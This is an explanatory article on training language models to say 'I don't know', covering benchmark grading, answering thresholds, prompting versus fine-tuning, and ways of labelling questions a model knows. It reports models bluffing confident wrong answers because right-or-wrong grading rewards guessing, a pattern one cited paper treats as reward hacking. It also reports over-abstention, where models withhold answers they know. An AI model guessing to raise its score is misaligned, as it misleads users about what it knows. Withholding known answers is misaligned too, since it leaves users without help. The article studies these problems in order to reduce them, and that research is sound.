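# Training language models to say "I don't know"

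## Why models guess, and when abstaining pays

Large language models generate text by computing a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, given the text so far. They answer questions using patterns learned in training and stored in their numerical weights. When the weights do not contain the answer, the models tend to produce a plausible but false one, which researchers call a hallucination. A model can instead abstain, which means saying "I don't know" or something similar because it may not know the answer. Abstention is different from refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request, and which has its own training.

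Models don't always abstain when told to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such guesses to the way developers train and grade models.

### The stages of training

Developers usually build a model in four stages. The first, pretraining, adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word more probable across a huge body of text. This rewards the model for resembling that text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same next-word objective to a much smaller set of questions paired with good answers. This rewards the model for imitating those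 answers, including their confident tone and any facts that were not in its earlier training data.

In preference training, human or automated raters compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this teaches models to maximise apparent confidence and fluency instead of accuracy. The last stage is reinforcement learning with checked answers. The model attempts each problem many times, and a program compares each final answer with a stored one. Usually, a match earns 1 and any other response, including "I don't know", earns 0.

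### Errors from pretraining

Kalai and colleagues treat pretraining separately from the later stages, which they group together as post-training. For pretraining they compare writing with judging. Take all the plausible statements on some matter and split them into the valid ones, V, and the erroneous ones, E. Now build a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier on this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their theorem then sets a floor under the errors the model makes when it writes:

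error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text.

The factor of two arises from both kinds of classifier mistake. Each error that the classifier wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Each valid statement that the classifier wrongly rejects makes up twice as large a share of the training text as of the test, but the model gives it little probability. If δ is small, the model must assign the missing probability to other statements below the cut-off. Valid statements can receive at most |V|/|E| of it, and the rest goes to errors.

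Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better by rescaling its probabilities. Birthdays are a clear example of the result, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and no pattern links a name to a date. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate for such arbitrary facts: if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should err on at least 20% of birthday facts.

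Later training could remove these errors. A system that looked up stored questions in a table of answers, used a calculator for arithmetic, and output "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero. The second half of the argument explains why it has not.

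### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best candidate answer has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. On average, a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point, and a random guess on a multiple-choice question with four options scores a quarter of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never among the best responses, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is correct. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher.

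Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined in mid-2025 used binary grading with no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten came from two curated leaderboards, and the other two were SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions from dozens of fields. In the exception, WildBench, a language model scores chat replies from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so a bluff may outscore an honest abstention even there. Ten hand-picked tests are a small sample, but OpenAI and Google quoted some of them when releasing models.

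Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes two ways that benchmark grading affects models. Developers choose which models to release partly by their scores, and some benchmarks are also used as training problems for reinforcement learning, where abstaining earns the same zero as a wrong numerical answer. How much of today's guessing comes from these two routes is still unknown. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for not abstaining as causes, but do not separate the two experimentally.

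### The answering threshold

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that each question's instructions state a penalty for errors. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar marking. Unlike most earlier work on hallucination, the proposal makes the penalty explicit and adds it to mainstream benchmarks instead of a specialised test that few developers optimise for.

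The rule behind these numbers takes two lines to derive. Let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong answer lose L and an abstention earn r, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering then earns, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

and this exceeds r when

p > (L + r)/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. Answering scores better than abstaining when the probability of being right is above it. When r = 0, the threshold is L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 beside the 0.75 target, but their formula gives 3.) Setting both L and r to zero gives ordinary grading, with a threshold of zero.

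Ravikumar credits the rule to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in automatic recognition. Ravikumar also notes that the three scores affect how models rank only through the threshold they set. For example, a scheme that deducts 1 point for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining has a threshold of 0.5. A scheme that deducts nothing for a wrong answer and gives half a point for abstaining has the same threshold, so both rank any set of models in the same order. The same three-way scoring can also serve as a reward during training, where it is called a ternary reward.

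Stating the threshold matters because how often a model should abstain depends on the penalty for wrong answers, and a model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't told. If the instructions state the threshold, one model can be best at every setting by abstaining exactly when its chance of being right falls below it. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An examiner can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

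### Four outcomes on a hundred questions

A question counts as known to a model if the model answers it correctly often enough by some stated test, and as unknown otherwise. A question that is unknown to a small model may therefore be known to a larger one. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between its known and unknown questions when it has no documents or search to consult.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model knows the answers to 60 and doesn't know the other 40. For simplicity, whenever it answers, it gets the known questions right and the unknown ones wrong. After some abstention training, it behaves as follows.

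| | Answered | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 45 (right) | 15 | 60 |
| Unknown | 5 (wrong) | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 5 of them wrong. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 50%. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 10%. Its error rate, which many papers call the hallucination rate, is the share of all 100 questions that it answers wrongly, or 5%. Over-abstention is the share of questions the model knows but declines to answer. If it knows 60 of the questions and declines 15 of those, its over-abstention is 25%.

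The next table compares this model with the same model before training, when it answered every question, and with a program that always abstains. Each score is the total over the 100 questions, and an abstention scores zero.

| | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate | Over-abstention | Score, L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 60 | 20 | −60 | −300 |
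| Trained to abstain | 50% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 45 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Always abstains | 0% | undefined | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary grading ranks the model that never abstains first, but under any of the three penalties the trained model scores higher than it does. The program that always abstains makes no errors but is useless, because it withholds all 60 answers that the model could have given. An error rate therefore means little without coverage or over-abstention. At L = 9, the trained model only ties with the program that always abstains, because it is right on exactly 90% of the questions it attempts. Ravikumar gives the general condition that a model beats always abstaining only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the threshold.

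Real models have failed to meet that condition. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model was two points more accurate, but its selective risk was about 76%, compared with about 54% for the newer one. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, even the newer model would score −4 per hundred questions, below the 0 scored by a program that always abstains. Ravikumar re-scored eight models from 2024 on the same test and found that, at that penalty, always abstaining would beat all of them. GPT-4o, which ranked second on accuracy, dropped to sixth.

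### What abstention costs

Penalties can improve a model's choices only as far as the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) conjecture that models cannot do this well enough, which is the most serious objection to treating abstention as the cure for hallucination. They distinguish calibration from discrimination. A model that has 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not discriminate between right and wrong answers.

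AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues find published values of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions. They simulate a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% through abstention means discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95, which no reported method reaches on questions of this kind. Yona and colleagues argue that developers are often unwilling to lose that many correct answers, and recommend that the model keep its doubtful answers and word them as doubtful.

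The simulation suggests that abstaining loses many correct answers, but this does not justify guessing. If a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers and cannot divide the group further, its best policy is to give all of them when the penalty for an error is 1 and none when it is 3. Poor discrimination lowers the best score the model can achieve but does not change the threshold rule. The 5% target is also strict, and a looser one would lose fewer correct answers. Yona and colleagues accept that better methods of reading a model's internal states might ease the trade-off, but they doubt that any one signal of truth covers the long tail of rare facts.

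Ravikumar addresses a different objection, that benchmarks don't have to change because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention through post-training while the main benchmarks stayed binary. The reply rests largely on a measurement by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason at length worsened abstention by 24% on average, though across only two pairs of models. OpenAI's own SimpleQA figures suggest the opposite, since abstention rose from 1% to 52% between two of its models while accuracy fell two points. Developers can seemingly resist the pressure from binary grading if they accept some loss of rank, and reforming the benchmarks would reduce that loss.

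A scoring rule can't give a model a fact it lacks. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) agrees that abstention and better calibration help, but adds that the model still fails the task because its picture of the world is incomplete. Search and retrieval can fill some of the gaps, but Kalai and colleagues note that binary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

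### Questions that have no answer

A model may not know the answer to a question, or the question may be unanswerable. Ravikumar's example of an unanswerable question is asking a model with no clock or other tool for the current time in Park Forest Village. Other unanswerable questions rest on a false premise or leave out a detail that the answer depends on. "I don't know" is a reasonable response in all these cases. An examiner can label a question as unanswerable once for all models, but has to check separately whether each model knows, for example, the year of an obscure treaty, because that depends on the model's training.

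Results on one kind of question do not show how a model will do on the other. A model might learn to spot requests for the current time from their wording alone, without using any estimate of what it knows. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) points out that SelfAware, an earlier benchmark, covers questions that are unanswerable in principle but not facts that a particular model lacks.

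### Where the idea came from

In machine learning, Chow's option of rejecting a doubtful case became known as selective prediction. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed the trade-off between coverage and risk in 2010. In 2020, Amita Kamath, Robin Jia and Percy Liang applied selective prediction to question answering, using a separate component to decide when the system should abstain.

In an April 2023 talk on reinforcement learning and truthfulness at the University of California, Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made an influential case for training the language model itself to abstain. He began with supervised fine-tuning, where the person who writes an example answer cannot tell what the model knows. Training on an answer that contains a fact the model lacks teaches it to assert things without a basis, while training on "I don't know" when the model has the fact teaches it to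 withhold knowledge. Three years later, Yona and colleagues describe the same difficulty and add that a fixed set of labels becomes outdated as the model's knowledge changes.

Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning. The model answers from the knowledge in its weights and receives a high reward for a correct answer, a low one for a wrong answer, and an intermediate one for saying it doesn't know. As long as someone can check the answers, trainers don't need to work out beforehand what the model knows.

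## Deciding whether a prompt is enough

The easiest way to make a model abstain is to ask it to in the prompt, the text the model receives with each question. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can try it within hours, even on a commercial model whose weights are secret. Training is worth the effort only if it works better than the best available prompt.

### Ways of asking

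The simplest prompt tells the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. A prompt can also state the penalty for a wrong answer, show worked examples that include some "I don't know" answers, or ask the model how confident it is.

Worked examples in the prompt have had uneven results. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) tested them on three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with both answerable and unanswerable questions. The examples raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2% for the model with 3 billion weights and from 56.9% to 66.2% for the one with 32 billion, but lowered it from 47.2% to 45.9% for the one with 7 billion. One fine-tuned version of the smallest model abstained on fewer unanswerable questions than the prompted version (51.9% against 59.2%), but also wrongly abstained on fewer answerable ones (17.3% against 23.2%).

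In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used prompts that combine a request for the model's confidence, a scoring rule and five short principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Their main prompt offers 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering scores better on average only when the model is more than 70% likely to be right. After each abstention, they ask the model for its best guess, which shows how many correct answers it withheld. The questions come from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

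Without any instruction to abstain, the three models below answered at least 96% of the questions and got between 44% and 68% of those answers wrong. The confidence cut-off in the table keeps the answers with the highest stated confidence, up to the same coverage as I-CALM, regardless of whether the model chose to abstain.

| Model | Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
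| GPT-5 mini | Plain permission | 29% | 22% | 53% |
| | Confidence cut-off | 56% | 32% | 18% |
| | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain permission | 70% | 33% | 16% |
| | Confidence cut-off | 71% | 33% | 15% |
| | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain permission | 0.2% | 12% | 99% |
| | Confidence cut-off | 45% | 57% | 36% |
| | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 20% |

Plain permission to abstain worked tolerably on Gemini, but GPT-5 mini lost more than half of its correct answers and Llama answered almost nothing. I-CALM avoided those extremes. Its request for confidence seems to prevent blanket abstention, since GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25% when Zong and colleagues removed it. Removing the scores instead raised coverage to 76%, and removing the principles raised it to 68%, but both changes let more errors through.

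Even so, with I-CALM the models were right on only 48% to 68% of the questions they answered. The announced scores require 70%, so a program that always abstains would have scored higher. GPT-5 mini under plain permission reached 78%, but only by answering far fewer questions.

### Whether models respond to penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested the effect of stating penalties for wrong answers in the prompt. They used eleven leading models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. The prompts told the model to maximise its expected score, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. A control prompt allowed abstention but mentioned no penalty. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), MedQA (medical licensing) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

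| Test | Model | Abstention, no penalty stated | Abstention, penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | All eleven | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| MedQA | All eleven | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | GPT-4o | 4.91% | 20.76% |
| GPQA | DeepSeek-Chat | 1.56% | 10.94% |

No model abstained on any of the 1,273 MedQA questions at any penalty, though the models got between 6% and 36% of them wrong. Answering everything can be sensible when the penalty is low. A model that errs on 6% of questions still averages 0.64 points a question with a penalty of 5 for each mistake. With a penalty of 25, it loses an average of 0.56 points a question and would do better to abstain on everything. GPT-4o responded most strongly to the penalties on GPQA, where the models' accuracy ranged from 24% to 74%. But at a penalty of 100, when a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, GPT-4o still answered four in five questions.

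Models trained to reason at length did no better. In one GSM8K reply, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the problem was ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply given the 5-point penalty, and then gave a wrong number. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none, and they put the penalty into the training reward instead.

Later tests support part of this conclusion. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 for models including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the models kept answering almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Applying the threshold rule outside the model, to its stated confidence, did help. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10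 and above, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models in that comparison improved, but their stated confidence was so far above their accuracy that they still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining.

The I-CALM results for GPT-5 mini suggest that models respond more to the mention of a reward than to its size. Zong and colleagues used a prompt without the principles and raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. This raised the confidence threshold for answering from 0.7 to above 0.99, but selective risk stayed at about 42%. They then returned the penalty to 1 and raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, so that even an answer certain to be correct was worth less than "I don't know". Selective risk fell to 28.5%, but the model still gave 68% of its correct answers, although the best policy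 was to always abstain.

The claim that frontier models almost never abstain, however, is out of date. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, eight current models abstained on 0% to 63% of the questions that included a correct option. Two OpenAI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra and ChatGPT Astra, were at the extremes, while Anthropic's Claude models abstained on 36% to 49%. Much of this abstention depended little on whether a correct option was available. When the testers replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models.

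Some frontier models adjust to a stated threshold, though not enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested their own proposal on four of them. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 each scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave the same kind of rule to twelve versions of four small open models and measured the effects of the threshold and the wording separately. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it reduced abstention by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

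Models that already abstain on more than 90% of questions have little room to abstain more, but Moon found the same insensitivity in four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66%. Moon also told the twelve versions the probability that their answer was right, and their decisions still barely depended on the threshold, so poor self-knowledge does not fully explain the insensitivity either. The models had at most 32 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

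### Abstention as a response to wording

Other changes of wording also had large effects. At the same 0.75 threshold, Moon's models abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt expressed the rule as point penalties, and on 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. When the prompt permitted abstention without giving a threshold, they abstained on 55%.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that an extra answer option can be enough to make models abstain. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 1,000 logic problems, each definitely true or false. When "Unknown" was a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. When they replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models gave that word as their final answer instead,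 and abstention changed by at most 6.2 points. One reply described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues argue from this that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention. The substitution shows that the word "Unknown" isn't necessary, but uncertainty still plays some part. A third choice beside "true" and "false" is easy to read as "undetermined". The models also abstained more on harder problems and picked "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer.

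Ling and colleagues also repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, this time without the option to abstain. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, it knew roughly a third of these and guessed at the rest. Whether the abstentions were mistakes depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. As a group, the problems were worth answering if the penalty is 1 point, but not if it is 3.

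The extra option made little difference in ordinary multiple-choice tests, where the same models chose "Unknown" on 0.2% to 7.4% of questions, and on at most 2.5% in MedQA. The format may therefore partly explain why Mohamadi and colleagues found no abstention on MedQA, since their prompt offered "I don't know" as a fifth option after four ordinary ones. An abstention rate measured with one prompt and one question format is weak evidence of how the model will behave with another.

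### Training that depends on the prompt

A model trained to abstain may still depend on the prompt to do so. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded two small models for abstaining on unanswerable questions (*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*). One of them, Qwen3-4B, recognised 5.5% of unanswerable maths problems before training and 74% to 78% afterwards, depending on the version.

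A separate experiment included an explicit instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the training prompts and none of the test prompts. Accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero.

One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only the replies a model produces. If the model almost never abstained without the instruction, training prompts that lacked it produced almost no abstentions to reward, and the model could learn to abstain only when instructed. Wang, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. The experiment covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show whether abstention depends as much on the instruction when a question has an answer the model doesn't know.

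Moon found a similar weakness after fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to follow stated thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, the tuned model answered 1% of questions. When Moon also asked it to reply in a few words, it answered more than 93%.

### Choosing between them

A prompt takes little effort to write, though it lengthens every query. Training takes far more and doesn't always work better. At the 0.75 threshold, Moon's fine-tuned OLMo model did no better than the best of three prompting methods, which included giving eight worked examples and asking for confidence before the decision. The same fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from −0.054 to 0.088, although Moon ran that version only once. To compare the two approaches fairly, a developer would try several prompts first and ask the model for a guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did. Otherwise, a prompt that makes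 the model abstain more often on all questions can be mistaken for one that makes it abstain on the questions it would get wrong.

Prompts can make a model that answers nearly everything answer much less, but the control is coarse. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 will make it abstain whenever it should under that penalty. A developer who needs a particular error rate can withhold answers when the model's confidence falls below a cut-off, or train the model. Training also seems the better option when the developer cannot control the prompt, for example when releasing open weights, provided that both the training and test prompts include some with no instruction to abstain.

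A prompt is easy to reverse, since deleting the instruction restores the old behaviour. The same model can be used in a medical product with a cautious instruction and in a quiz game without it. Undoing training means going back to the earlier weights, and training can also alter other abilities. Wang, Yang and colleagues included maths problems in their reinforcement learning. Afterwards, Qwen3-4B's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 50% to between 43% and 48%, while the other model's score rose from 39% to about 50%.

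A prompt needs no labelled data, but the developer needs enough questions with known answers to check the result. A confidence cut-off applied outside the model needs some labels to turn the model's confidence into a realistic probability. For OLMo 3 7B at the 0.75 threshold, Moon's cut-off scored lower than always abstaining when it had 100 labelled questions, and higher when it had 200. Training usually needs thousands of questions with checkable answers. For fine-tuning, the developer must also work out which of those questions the particular model can answer.

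## Finding the questions a model cannot answer

To fine-tune a model to say "I don't know", a developer first sorts the training questions into those the model knows and those it doesn't. The developer asks the model each question, grades its answers, and labels the question unknown if fewer than a set number are right. The unknown questions then get "I don't know" as their target answer, while the known ones keep a correct answer.

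Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for the questions that Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, could not answer reliably. They sampled ten answers from the model to each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. By that test, 45% of their trivia test questions counted as known, as did 25% of Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

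Fine-tuning a model on labels made for another model can reduce how many questions it answers correctly. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on labels made for it, it answered 29% of test questions correctly, compared with 18% on labels made for Mistral 7B and 9% on labels made for Baichuan2 7B. They attribute these drops to the large number of "I don't know" labels in the other models' sets, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm comes from the mismatch itself.

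### Rules that use reference answers

Checking a single answer takes the least compute. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ask the model each question once and treat the question as known if the answer matches the reference. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw 256 answers to each question and label it unknown only if none of them is right.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sort questions into four grades of knowledge instead of two. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S in ten prompts, each with different worked examples. For each prompt they collect 16 randomly sampled answers and one greedy answer, in which the model always chooses the most probable next word fragment.

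| Grade | Greedy answers | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with every prompt | Any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some prompts | Any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

A developer who needs only two labels, known and unknown, has to choose which categories in this table count as known. For PaLM 2-S, 24% of the questions are known if only HighlyKnown counts, and 64% if one right answer is enough.

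### How often the rules mislabel a question

If each sampled answer to a question is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of n samples is right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a question that the model answers correctly 10% of the time, the chance of no right answer in ten samples is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A rule that counts a question as known if at least one of ten samples is right would therefore label about a third of such questions unknown and the rest known.

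Drawing more samples makes the same rule more lenient. If a model answers a question correctly only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 samples is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.92. The next table gives the chance that each rule labels a question as known.

| Chance that an answer is right | One answer, right | At least 1 of 10 | At least 5 of 10 | All 10 | At least 1 of 256 |
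|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0.2% | 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | 8% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 62% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 35% | 100% |

The 25% row describes a blind guess on a question with four options. If a model guesses on 40 such questions, a single check will label about ten of them as known. The 256-sample rule would label all 40 as known, so it is useless for multiple choice. Requiring five right answers out of ten would label only about three as known. Some models favour one option letter regardless of the question and will repeat the same lucky guess, so the developer should also shuffle the options between samples.

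### Labelling by disagreement

A developer without reference answers can look at how much the model's answers vary. If it gives the same answer every time, it probably knows it, and if the answers scatter, it is probably guessing. The usual measure of scatter is entropy. If M samples contain several distinct answers, and answer i appears cᵢ times, then

entropy = −Σ (cᵢ/M) ln(cᵢ/M).

In a variant of their method, Zhang and colleagues sample ten answers to each question, compute the entropy of those answers, and mark the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure. The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers are the same, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten are different.

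Plain entropy treats every difference in wording as a disagreement. Suppose a model, asked ten times for the capital of France, replies "Paris" six times, "It is Paris" three times and "Lyon" once. The entropy is 0.90, although nine of the ten answers agree. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, which here gives one group of nine and one group of one, and an entropy of 0.33. With a cut-off of 0.5, plain entropy would label the question unknown, while semantic entropy would label it known.

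In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) put two answers in the same group if a second language model judges that, given the question, each implies the other. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on labels from three rules and scored each resulting model by its distance from one that answers everything correctly, which scores 0. A model that always abstains scores 0.71, and one that gets everything wrong scores 1.

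| Source of labels | Sentence answers, same datasets | Sentence answers, new datasets | Short answers, same datasets | Short answers, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.364 | 0.406 | 0.428 | 0.473 |
| One checked answer | 0.399 | 0.438 | 0.469 | 0.508 |
| Plain entropy | 0.521 | 0.541 | 0.438 | 0.485 |
| No fine-tuning | 0.380 | 0.425 | 0.467 | 0.525 |

With sentence-length answers, plain entropy made the model much worse than no fine-tuning, because a model can phrase the same fact in many ways. With short answers, grouping them by meaning made little difference. The quality of the grouping also matters. When Tjandra and colleagues used a smaller model to compare meanings, the first figure in the table rose from 0.364 to 0.411, which is worse than the result without fine-tuning.

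The comparison somewhat favours the entropy rules, because Tjandra and colleagues tried nine cut-offs between 0.25 and 2.25 for each of them and kept the one that did best on a validation set, whereas the one-answer rule had nothing to adjust. Choosing the cut-off this way requires reference answers for the validation questions, so the method still needs some reference answers, though fewer.

Zhang and colleagues had mixed results with plain entropy. They scored their models on how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On this measure, labels based on entropy did better than labels based on checking a single answer in all six comparisons on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, but in only two of six on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

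### Errors that look like knowledge

Disagreement between samples can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied cases in which the model's greedy answer was wrong and all 15 random samples matched it. As models grew larger, other errors became much rarer, but these consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly.

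Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy separated ordinary errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, around or below chance. This is almost true by definition, since a consistent error has zero entropy and no cut-off can catch it. The problem is worse when the developer trains the model on its own answers to low-entropy questions, as Tjandra and colleagues do, because this reinforces the mistake.

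Reference answers solve most of this problem. Without them, a second model can help. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. Comparing answers across model families should expose many consistent errors, but not misconceptions that both models learned from the same sources.

Entropy can also be high when the model knows the answer. A model that can list all of Dickens's novels might name a different one each time someone asks it for one.

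### Grading, wording and partly known facts

Rules that use reference answers depend on the grader. Text matching is quick, but it can reject a correct answer that paraphrases the reference or is more or less specific, such as a city instead of a country. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier tests in which text matching agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and just over 80% on Natural Questions.

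Strict labelling rules magnify grading errors. If a grader randomly rejects 10% of right answers, a question that the model always answers correctly will pass a rule requiring ten right answers out of ten only 35% of the time. The 256-sample rule requires only one right answer, so if the grader randomly accepts 1% of wrong answers, the rule will label a question that the model never gets right as known 92% of the time. Real graders tend to repeat a mistake on the same wording, so more samples don't average it out.

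A poor grader can do a lot of damage during reinforcement learning. When Wei and colleagues graded answers with simple rules, their model got almost none right and 3.6% wrong, and abstained on the rest. With a language model as the grader, it got 57% right and 19% wrong. A language model is slower than simple rules and also makes mistakes, so the developer should check a sample of its grades by hand, especially on questions near the cut-off.

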